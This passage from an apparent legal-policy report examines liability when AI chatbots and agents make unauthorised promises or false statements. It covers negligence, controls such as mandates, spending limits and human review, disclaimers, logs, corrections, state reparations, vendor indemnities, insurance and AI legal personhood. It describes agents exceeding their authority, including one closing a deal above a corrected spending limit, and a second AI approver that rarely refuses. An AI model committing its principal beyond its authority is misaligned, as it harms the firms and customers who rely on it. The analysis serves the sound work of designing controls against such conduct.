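A firm that knows its agent sometimes makes unauthorised promises can't easily claim that the next one was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues argue that, given the published incidents, deployers already know or ought to know that such harm can occur. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. If a hotel should have expected its booking agent to make some unauthorised promises, the harm is foreseeable even if the hotel never guessed that the agent would promise a couple a free wedding reception.

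Foreseeability alone doesn't make a firm careless. Courts also consider how serious the harm could be and how much it would cost to prevent. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

A measured error rate gives the court a figure for P. Without one, the customer's lawyers would have to argue from a few anecdotes.

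This gives firms a reason not to test their agents, because the results can be used against them. But a firm that doesn't test is hardly safer, since a claimant can cite published rates and the firm will have no results of its own to counter them. Published rates are weaker evidence than a firm's own tests, because Liu's simulated opponents exploited mistakes more ruthlessly than most customers would, and a particular shop's agent may have fewer powers or better controls.

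The German clinic lost with much the same argument that a firm might base on these figures, namely that customers should know better than to trust an AI.

### Controls, from fixed scripts to signed mandates

Fixed scripts, like the ones Victoria Shi reads, are the strictest control because the system can't make a promise that isn't in the script. A script can still be wrong if its author makes a mistake or nobody updates it, as happened with the Navy's outdated pension form. A scripted system also can't answer questions the author didn't anticipate, so it is unsuitable for most customer service.

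A principal can allow a little more freedom by letting the system interpret the question and then display a passage that staff have already checked, without rewriting it. An accurate passage can still mislead if it doesn't apply to the person asking, for example if a traveller with a non-refundable ticket gets the paragraph about flexible tickets. The control is weaker still if the system may paraphrase. The Hangzhou chatbot looked up documents before answering and still invented a university campus.

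A principal can let its agent talk freely but require a person to approve any binding commitment. This works only if the system recognises commitments. A filter that looks for words such as "offer" and "agree" might miss "sounds reasonable", which is the problem BMW Toronto had.

Approval also takes time that staff may not have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. People under that pressure will skim or approve without reading. Using a second AI as the approver is faster, but when Anthropic's shop did this, the second AI approved eight requests for every one it refused.

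Ordinary software outside the model can enforce limits on spending and subject matter. A payment system might reject any purchase over $10,000, even if the agent has agreed to it. Liu tested a guard like this on one model, and it stopped nearly all unauthorised deals. It did nothing to stop the agent from revealing secrets, because it checked actions and not messages. A shop has the same problem if its order system blocks an 80% discount that its chatbot has already promised. The customer may then argue that the chatbot had apparent authority to offer it.

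Such limits can also go out of date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its access system. The agent checked the figure only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, and closes a deal above the new limit. The paper suggests making the agent ask for confirmation before the final commitment and giving the principal a cooling-off period afterwards. A limit on each purchase should also be combined with a limit on total spending, or an agent could make fifty purchases of $9,000 each.

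A signed mandate is a digital document that shows the other side what the agent may do. The server buyer's mandate might name the company and its agent, allow purchases of server hardware up to $10,000 and expire on Friday. The company signs it with its secret key. Before closing the deal, the seller's software checks the signature, compares the price with the limit and confirms with the company's computer that the mandate is still in force. The mandate also identifies the buyer. Riedl and Desai consider the lack of this information a gap in how computer scientists usually design agents, because people need to know who the principal is to decide whether to do business with them.

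The final check is essential because a seller relying on Monday's copy of the mandate would see a valid signature and the old $20,000 limit. The company would then be worse off than with no mandate, because its own signed document would have led the seller to believe that the agent had authority.

A mandate can also be technically valid but legally defective. If a junior engineer with access to the company's key signs a mandate for $1 million, the software will accept it. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols for AI agents can show that an agent had technical permission, but not whether someone validly granted it legal authority. They propose an independent registry that would link each agent to a legally responsible person and to terms that software checks before every act. The registry would help only if counterparties refused to deal with unregistered agents.

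None of these controls helps with an agent the firm doesn't know about. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have employees using AI agents without approval. Many firms may therefore benefit more from an inventory of their agents than from a better spending limit.

### What human review is worth

In a hypothetical example, a firm's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a year, and 1% of them (1,000) involve a commitment such as a discount or refund. If the chatbot exceeds its authority in 2% of those, it makes 20 unauthorised commitments a year. At $500 each, they cost the firm $10,000.

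Having an employee review all 1,000 conversations before the chatbot commits to anything costs $4,000, at $4 each. If the employee catches 90% of the unauthorised commitments, the review prevents 18 of them and saves $9,000. The firm is $5,000 better off than it would be without the review, though it still loses $1,000 on the two commitments the employee misses.

The result depends heavily on the stakes:

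| Loss per unauthorised commitment | Total loss without review | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2,000 | $1,800 | $4,000 | $2,200 worse off |
| $500 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 better off |
| $5,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $4,000 | $86,000 better off |

Review saves more than it costs once the average loss exceeds about $222 ($4,000 divided by 18). If the chatbot exceeded its authority 10% of the time instead of 2%, the threshold would fall to about $44.

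The saving also depends on the reviewer paying attention. At $500 a mistake, a tired employee who caught only 40% of mistakes would save exactly what the review cost. It also depends on the filter that selects the 1,000 conversations for review. If the filter misses a tenth of the unauthorised commitments, the saving falls from $9,000 to $8,100.

A firm could let the chatbot give small discounts by itself and send anything that might cost more than $222 to a human. This would also protect the firm from rare, very expensive mistakes that an average can hide, for example if the chatbot agreed to a $1 million order in one of 1,000 conversations about discounts.

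Under Hand's formula, a court would compare the $4,000 cost of review with the $9,000 loss it would prevent, and might well find that the firm was careless not to review. The court would also count customers' losses. If the firm could disown all 20 commitments and leave its customers to bear the loss, review would save the firm nothing but would still be a reasonable precaution. A foreign ministry can't make this comparison as easily, because nobody knows how much harm a mistaken promise about a border would do.

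### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer costs less than any of these controls, but it protects a principal only if it makes relying on the AI unreasonable, which depends on the circumstances. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave an advertising agency a favourable reference for a client but stated that it did so "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that the disclaimer protected the bank, because a business that receives free information on those terms can't claim that the bank accepted responsibility for it.

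In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed an unsupported chimney, which later collapsed. A 1977 statute required the surveyor's disclaimer to be reasonable, and the judges held that it was not, partly because the surveyor knew that the buyer had in effect paid for the report and would probably rely on it. Someone asking a shop's chatbot about a product they are about to buy is more like the house buyer than like the advertising agency.

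A notice is most likely to work if the user sees it before acting and it includes what to do instead. "AI can make mistakes" is true of nearly every system and gives the user no way to tell which answers are wrong. "This assistant can't agree prices. Only an email from our sales team is an offer" is much better, because a customer who reads it has little reason to treat the chatbot's price as final. The firm must also follow its own notice, because if it regularly ships orders at the chatbot's prices without sending any email, customers can reasonably conclude that the notice doesn't apply.

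The notice also has to be consistent with the chatbot's purpose and its answers. A travel company can't invite customers to book through its chatbot and then say in small print that none of its fares are real. A general warning also won't count for much if the chatbot adds, "I've checked your booking and you can definitely cancel free of charge." The customer has no way to check such assurances, though the firm could prevent them.

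A disclaimer is a weaker defence against a regulator or consumer association that doesn't have to prove reliance. It also does nothing for people who never see it. If a newspaper repeats a double's answer without the disclaimer, its readers will take the answer at face value.

### What the logs must record

Neither side can prove much about a conversation without a reliable record of it. Even a genuine screenshot doesn't show what instructions the model had or whether anyone approved its answer. A useful log contains:

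- the exact words that each side sent, in order and with the time
- any notice that the user saw
- the version of the model, its instructions and the documents it consulted
- every action the agent took in another system, and the result
- the limits or mandate in force at that moment
- the name of anyone who approved a commitment, and what they saw when they approved it

The log must also connect these entries correctly. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) examines 1,980 old tau-bench runs to see whether agents had broken written policies. In most runs, more than one action had the same identification number, so a labelling program matched some completed actions with the results of unrelated ones. In a lawsuit, this kind of error could make it look as if a manager had approved a $2,000 refund when the approval was for $20. Giving every action its own number prevents these mismatches.

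Yu and colleagues recorded their test runs in an append-only log, where software can add entries but can't alter earlier ones. A firm that controls the whole system could still replace the log. To show that it hasn't, it can regularly send an outside organisation a hash of the log, which would expose any later change. Emailing customers a copy of their conversation is simpler and gives both sides the same text.

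Firms should keep logs, because a model asked afterwards why it made a promise can produce a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with what happened. They should also keep these records for as long as a customer could bring a claim. In England, for example, a customer usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. Privacy law may require a firm to delete personal details sooner if it no longer needs them, so the firm has to decide in advance which conversations could lead to a claim.

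### Withdrawing a mistaken statement

Taking the system offline is only the first step. When PMX AI disappeared from WhatsApp, its users stopped receiving new answers, but that did nothing to correct the old ones. Suppose an electricity supplier discovers that its chatbot has been telling customers they can leave their contracts without paying the usual £150 fee. It should:

1. Stop the chatbot from discussing the fee, and save its instructions and logs before changing anything.
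2. Search the logs for everyone who received the false answer, including versions in different words.
3. Write to each of them, quoting what the chatbot said, giving the correct rule and explaining what to do if they have already acted on the answer.
4. Publish the correction where the chatbot appeared, in case other people have seen or shared the answer.
5. Test the repaired chatbot with the same questions before putting it back.

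A named employee should send the letters. Customers who have learned that the chatbot was wrong have little reason to believe another message from it, and a vague message about fees could look like a scam. If the chatbot dealt with other companies' software, the supplier should also cancel the chatbot's mandate and notify those companies directly, because their software won't check a website for a notice unless it is designed to.

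The correction's effect depends on when it reaches customers. In common-law countries, a firm can usually withdraw an offer, but the withdrawal must reach the customer before the customer accepts. If the chatbot's answer was an offer to waive the fee and a customer has already accepted it, the letter can't cancel the agreement, though the supplier may still be able to argue that there was a mistake. If the answer was only false information, the letter makes further reliance on it unreasonable but doesn't remove losses customers have already suffered.

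In a lawsuit, the logs would reveal the error even without a frank letter, so the supplier would gain little by staying silent for fear of admitting liability. Meanwhile, each day of silence lets more customers cancel their contracts. For those who have already cancelled because of the answer, waiving the £150 would probably cost less than arguing about it.

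## Who pays and who answers: officials, directors, vendors and the AI itself

An electricity supplier that waives a £150 fee for customers its chatbot misled may want the money back from the company that built the chatbot. The supplier's shareholders may also ask which director approved the system. A government that has to make amends for its AI's statement faces similar questions from taxpayers and demands from the state it wronged.

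### What a state owes for a wrongful statement

A state must stop a wrongful act that is still going on, a duty international lawyers call *cessation*. A labour ministry whose chatbot tells the public not to employ members of a minority must fix the chatbot or take it offline. If circumstances require it, the state must also offer assurances that the breach won't happen again.

The state then owes full reparation for the injury, which can take three forms under Article 34 of the articles on state responsibility:

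- *Restitution* restores the situation that existed before the wrongful act. If a land office's chatbot unlawfully refused to register a foreign company's property, the office can register it now.
- *Compensation* pays for financial damage that restitution leaves. The same company could claim the rent it lost in the meantime, though tribunals are reluctant to award speculative profits.
- *Satisfaction* deals with injuries that money can't measure, such as an affront to another state. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology.

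Restitution does little to repair the harm from most false statements. A defence ministry can withdraw a threat its chatbot made, but it can't undo a neighbouring state's mobilisation in response. The neighbour could claim compensation for the cost of mobilising, minus any costs it incurred by ignoring a retraction.

Under Article 32, a state cannot rely on its domestic law to justify withholding reparation. Richmond, the Navy welder, lost because Congress had not authorised the payment he wanted, but the United States could not refuse reparation to another state on that ground.

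### What an apology achieves

A correction tells people what is true and discourages them from relying on the error. An apology acknowledges that the state did wrong, which may matter more to the injured state, but it isn't always enough. In *LaGrand*, the United States apologised to Germany for failing to tell two German brothers that they could contact their consulate. Arizona had executed both men. The International Court of Justice held that an apology was not enough where such a failure had led to long detention or a severe sentence. But it accepted, as a general assurance against repetition, the detailed measures the United States was taking to inform foreign prisoners of their rights. A ministry whose chatbot has misled foreigners would likewise do better to describe its repairs and tests than to promise to be more careful.

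Sometimes the injured state gets only a ruling. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court declared that British minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty and treated that declaration as satisfaction in itself.

An apology must come from an appropriate official. If an interactive double composed "We are sorry" by itself, no official would have acknowledged the wrong. A minister could approve an apology for a scripted avatar to read, but the injured state might reasonably take the use of an avatar as a second insult.

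Article 37 also rules out humiliating or disproportionate demands. After the 1923 murders on Greek soil, an international conference of ambassadors demanded that Greece pay 50 million lire and have its fleet salute foreign flags. If a ministry's chatbot insulted another state today, that state could ask for an apology, and perhaps for disciplinary action against an official who had ignored warnings, but probably not for the foreign minister's resignation.

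### Recovering the money from a vendor

A firm that has compensated its customers may be able to recover part of the money from its supplier. In *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* (2024), a commentary on *Moffatt*, the Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght suggests that if another company had supplied Air Canada's chatbot platform, the airline could have brought that company into the case and claimed an indemnity, or reimbursement. The supplier would presumably have replied that the airline had trained the chatbot badly. Air Canada would then have needed evidence of the training, and the supplier evidence of how its platform had processed it, which few companies would take the trouble to gather over C$812.

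Moffatt could have tried to sue the supplier directly, but had no contract with it. When the commentary appeared, Ontario's courts had not decided whether a chatbot supplier owes a duty of care to its customers' customers.

A written indemnity settles some of this in advance, but software contracts often limit the vendor's total liability to about a year's fees. Suppose a ticket agency's chatbot misleads 4,000 customers about refunds, and the agency owes them $100 each, or $400,000. Half the loss comes from a fault in the vendor's software and half from an outdated refund policy that the agency uploaded. The vendor's share is $200,000, but the contract caps its liability at $60,000. Without insurance, the agency bears the remaining $340,000. If it has a policy that covers AI with a $25,000 deductible, the agency bears only the deductible, and the insurer pays the other $375,000 and recovers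 $60,000 from the vendor.

| Who bears the loss | Policy covers AI | Policy excludes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket agency | $25,000 | $340,000 |
| Vendor | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $315,000 | $0 |

An English court might strike out an unreasonable cap on liability in a vendor's standard terms, under the same 1977 statute that defeated the surveyor's disclaimer. Even then, the agency would recover only what the vendor could pay.

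### Insurers that exclude AI

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for general liability insurance. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the exclusion is optional, but a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal (2026) that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use ISO's AI exclusions. Some insurers go further and exclude any loss involving the use or development of AI, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

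The ISO exclusion would have made little difference to a case like Moffatt's, because general liability policies don't usually cover a customer's purely financial loss. The exclusion matters more if a chatbot tells someone to mix two dangerous cleaning products, or falsely accuses a competitor of fraud. For wrong prices and bad advice, firms rely on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are now spreading to those policies too, and that most policyholders haven't checked theirs.

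Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber insurance. Older policies did not mention hacking, so insurers excluded it and then sold separate cover for it. The same may be happening with AI. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a standalone policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). With a separate premium, a firm could at least see how much its insurer expects the chatbot's mistakes to cost.

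### Ministers, officials and managing directors

Taxpayers usually pay when a government is liable, and shareholders when a company is, so the person who approved the AI may lose nothing. Legal liability means a court can punish that person or order them to pay. Political answerability means they must explain themselves to a parliament or to voters, who can remove them. A person can be subject to one without the other. The decree that made Albania's prime minister responsible for Diella, for example, mainly creates political answerability.

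A government can face severe political consequences that do nothing to compensate the people it harmed. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after the tax authority, with the help of risk-scoring software, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. A separate scheme offered the parents €30,000 each in compensation. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and stayed in office.

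The official who approved a chatbot is often harder to hold personally liable. A 1988 American statute protects federal employees from personal claims over most harm they negligently cause at work, and requires claimants to sue the government instead. But people generally can't sue the federal government for misrepresentation. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that employees keep their protection even when another rule blocks the claim against the government. Someone misled by a federal chatbot might therefore be unable to recover damages from either the employee or the government. Protecting employees is sensible, since few people would approve a useful system if they could lose their house over one wrong answer, but it is a poor reason to leave the misled person without compensation.

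Company directors have less formal protection, but English law doesn't normally make them pay for the company's careless statements. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a company that sold health food franchises gave two customers overoptimistic profit forecasts. The company failed, so they sued its managing director, Richard Mistlin. The House of Lords held that he was not liable, because he had no personal dealings with them and had not led them to think he was accepting responsibility himself. The company's brochure had advertised his experience, but that wasn't enough to make him personally liable.

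An interactive double of a managing director would make this argument harder to win. Mistlin never spoke to his company's customers, whereas a double uses the director's face and voice to address each of them by name. If it said "You have my personal word on these figures", a customer could plausibly argue that the director had accepted responsibility by approving a system that spoke this way. The director could answer that nobody intended the double to say that. A notice that the double speaks only for the company would probably help the director.

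Directors are personally liable for their own fraud. In 2002 the House of Lords held a director liable for lying to a bank, even though he lied on his company's behalf. The same reasoning would apply to a director who used an AI double to repeat a claim they knew was false. Directors' insurance may cover investigations and investors' claims over exaggerated statements about a company's AI, according to Jones Day, but such policies commonly exclude proven fraud.

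### The imitation of Wang Liqun

On 31 May 2025 a Chinese town government's social media account published a video in which an AI imitation of Wang Liqun, a professor known for his television lectures on history, promoted fitness tips. Wang had not given permission. After a public outcry, the authorities cancelled the account, questioned the staff responsible and cut ties with the outsiders involved, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Impersonation of Professor Wang Liqun by Local Government*. Officials said the video was meant to attract viewers.

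Blame moved from the town government, whose name was on the account, to its staff and then to the outside contractor. One Chinese news outlet objected in a headline that contracting out an official account doesn't remove responsibility for it. The objection is sound because viewers saw a government account, and only the government could decide who ran it. The contractor might well deserve to lose the work, but somebody in the town government had chosen the contractor and let it publish without an adequate check. The reported measures would have affected that person only if the staff questioned included them.

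None of the measures compensated Wang. China's Civil Code prohibits digital forgeries of a person's likeness and protects the voice in a similar way, so he could have brought a claim whatever happened to the staff. Cancelling the account also removed the obvious place to publish a correction for people who had seen the video.

China's national internet regulator later took similar action on a much larger scale. In November 2025, it announced penalties for accounts that used AI to imitate public figures in misleading marketing, and said that more than 11,000 impersonation accounts had been punished so far, as Jiang (2025) reported in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*. Closing an account stops its videos, but a contractor can open another.

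### Making the deployer pay every time

One way to stop each party from passing blame to the next is to make whoever deploys an AI answer for everything it says, however careful they were. Hinojosa comes close to this view, arguing that a firm should bear the risk of a chatbot it chose and controls. The court in Hamm applied a version of this rule when, without asking whether the German clinic was at fault, it ordered the clinic to stop making false claims. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and to pay for certain kinds of harm even without proof of fault.

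Holding the deployer responsible is attractive mainly because a victim can identify it from the name on the account. The deployer also gains from the system and can demand better terms from the vendor, which a member of the public can't do.

Critics object that a careful firm would have to pay for an answer nobody could have predicted. The ticket agency's $340,000 loss shows why this worries small businesses, which may have neither the bargaining power to remove a vendor's liability cap nor insurance that covers AI. But a business can limit what its AI discusses. The agency could have had its chatbot display the refund policy word for word or pass refund questions to an employee. Its customers had no comparable way to protect themselves. This is a convincing case for making the deployer pay when customers ask ordinary questions, though it should not have to pay someone who deliberately provoked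 the false answer.

### Making the deployer pay only for fault

The Hangzhou Internet Court took the opposite view when it cleared the chatbot company that Liang had sued. Its best argument was that a provider has limited ability to predict or control a model's answers, so strict liability might hold back a useful industry. A fault rule also gives firms more reason to test their chatbots than strict liability does, because good tests can defeat a claim as well as reduce the number of errors a firm has to pay for. California's AB 316 fits this position, because it stops firms from blaming the AI's autonomy but still lets them argue that they took reasonable care.

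Carelessness is hard for a customer to prove because the firm has the instructions, test results and logs, while the customer has only a screenshot. Even a customer who could see all the firm's records might find that nobody had been careless, and would then bear a loss caused by the firm's choice of technology.

Supporters of a fault standard can answer the problem of proof by changing who must produce the evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A similar rule for chatbots would make a fault standard much fairer, because a firm could not benefit from having kept no logs. It would not help the customer of a firm that had been careful, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether that customer should bear the loss.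 For small consumer claims, the case for making the firm pay seems stronger, because the firm can spread the cost across all its sales.

### Giving the AI limited legal personality

A more radical proposal is to make the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good the damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. If the scheme covered AI representatives, a public register might list each system, the deployer might buy insurance in the system's name, and a victim might sue the system and collect from the insurer.

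Legal personality for an AI would have precedents. Companies are legal persons without minds, and in some countries a claimant can sue a ship and have a court sell it to pay the debt. Legal personality would also give victims a single defendant. A driver who lost a payment through PMX AI could have claimed against its insurance without first working out whether the prime minister, his party or the contractor was responsible.

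Pope Leo XIV (2026) rejected legal personhood for AI in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October. He described machines as tools, not persons, and warned that legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility", according to the English text in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said people who suffered harm might have to confront "a faceless entity". He also called for clear accountability and "appropriate remedies for any harm caused", as quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Report from the Vatican*, so he was not objecting to compensation.

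Suppose a bank gives its AI adviser $50,000 of insurance and the adviser misleads 1,000 customers, who lose $200 each. If only the adviser is liable, the customers can recover just a quarter of the $200,000 they lost, and the bank keeps its profits. No director has to explain anything, because the court's judgment is against the software.

Defenders of legal personality could propose requiring much more insurance and making the deployer pay whatever the AI can't. That would answer most of the objection, but it would leave little reason to make the AI a legal person. The law can require insurance without giving the AI that status. Under a 2018 British statute, the insurer pays the victim when a car that is driving itself causes an accident, and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The victim gets quick payment from an obvious defendant, and the car doesn't have to be legally liable.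 The European Parliament itself concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Reserving some statements for humans

Money is a poor remedy for some statements, such as an ultimatum that starts a war. Leo XIV said that people must keep real and well-informed control over any decision about someone's life or liberty, or about using force. The principle extends naturally to statements that carry out or provoke such decisions. A government could require a named person to approve every threat of force, order to surrender, detention notice or promise to another state. An AI could still draft these statements, and a scripted avatar could still read them.

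Such a rule would prevent some disasters and also identify who answers for the statement. The Dutch ministers resigned over the work of a whole bureaucracy, whereas an official who signs an ultimatum can't easily claim somebody else decided to send it.

Human approval may become a formality, as it would for an embassy clerk with hundreds of visa replies to approve, and the signature may only provide someone to blame. Nor does a human signature guarantee good judgement, since people also make reckless threats without any help from AI.

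A short list of reserved statements would address much of this concern, because governments rarely issue ultimatums and an official can read each one properly. The rule would be useless for routine replies about visas or tax, which are too numerous for officials to read. Governments would also need to tell each other which statements they reserve and how to recognise a real approval. A ministry that received an ultimatum from its neighbour's chatbot, unsigned by any official, would then have good reason to check by telephone before mobilising its reservists.
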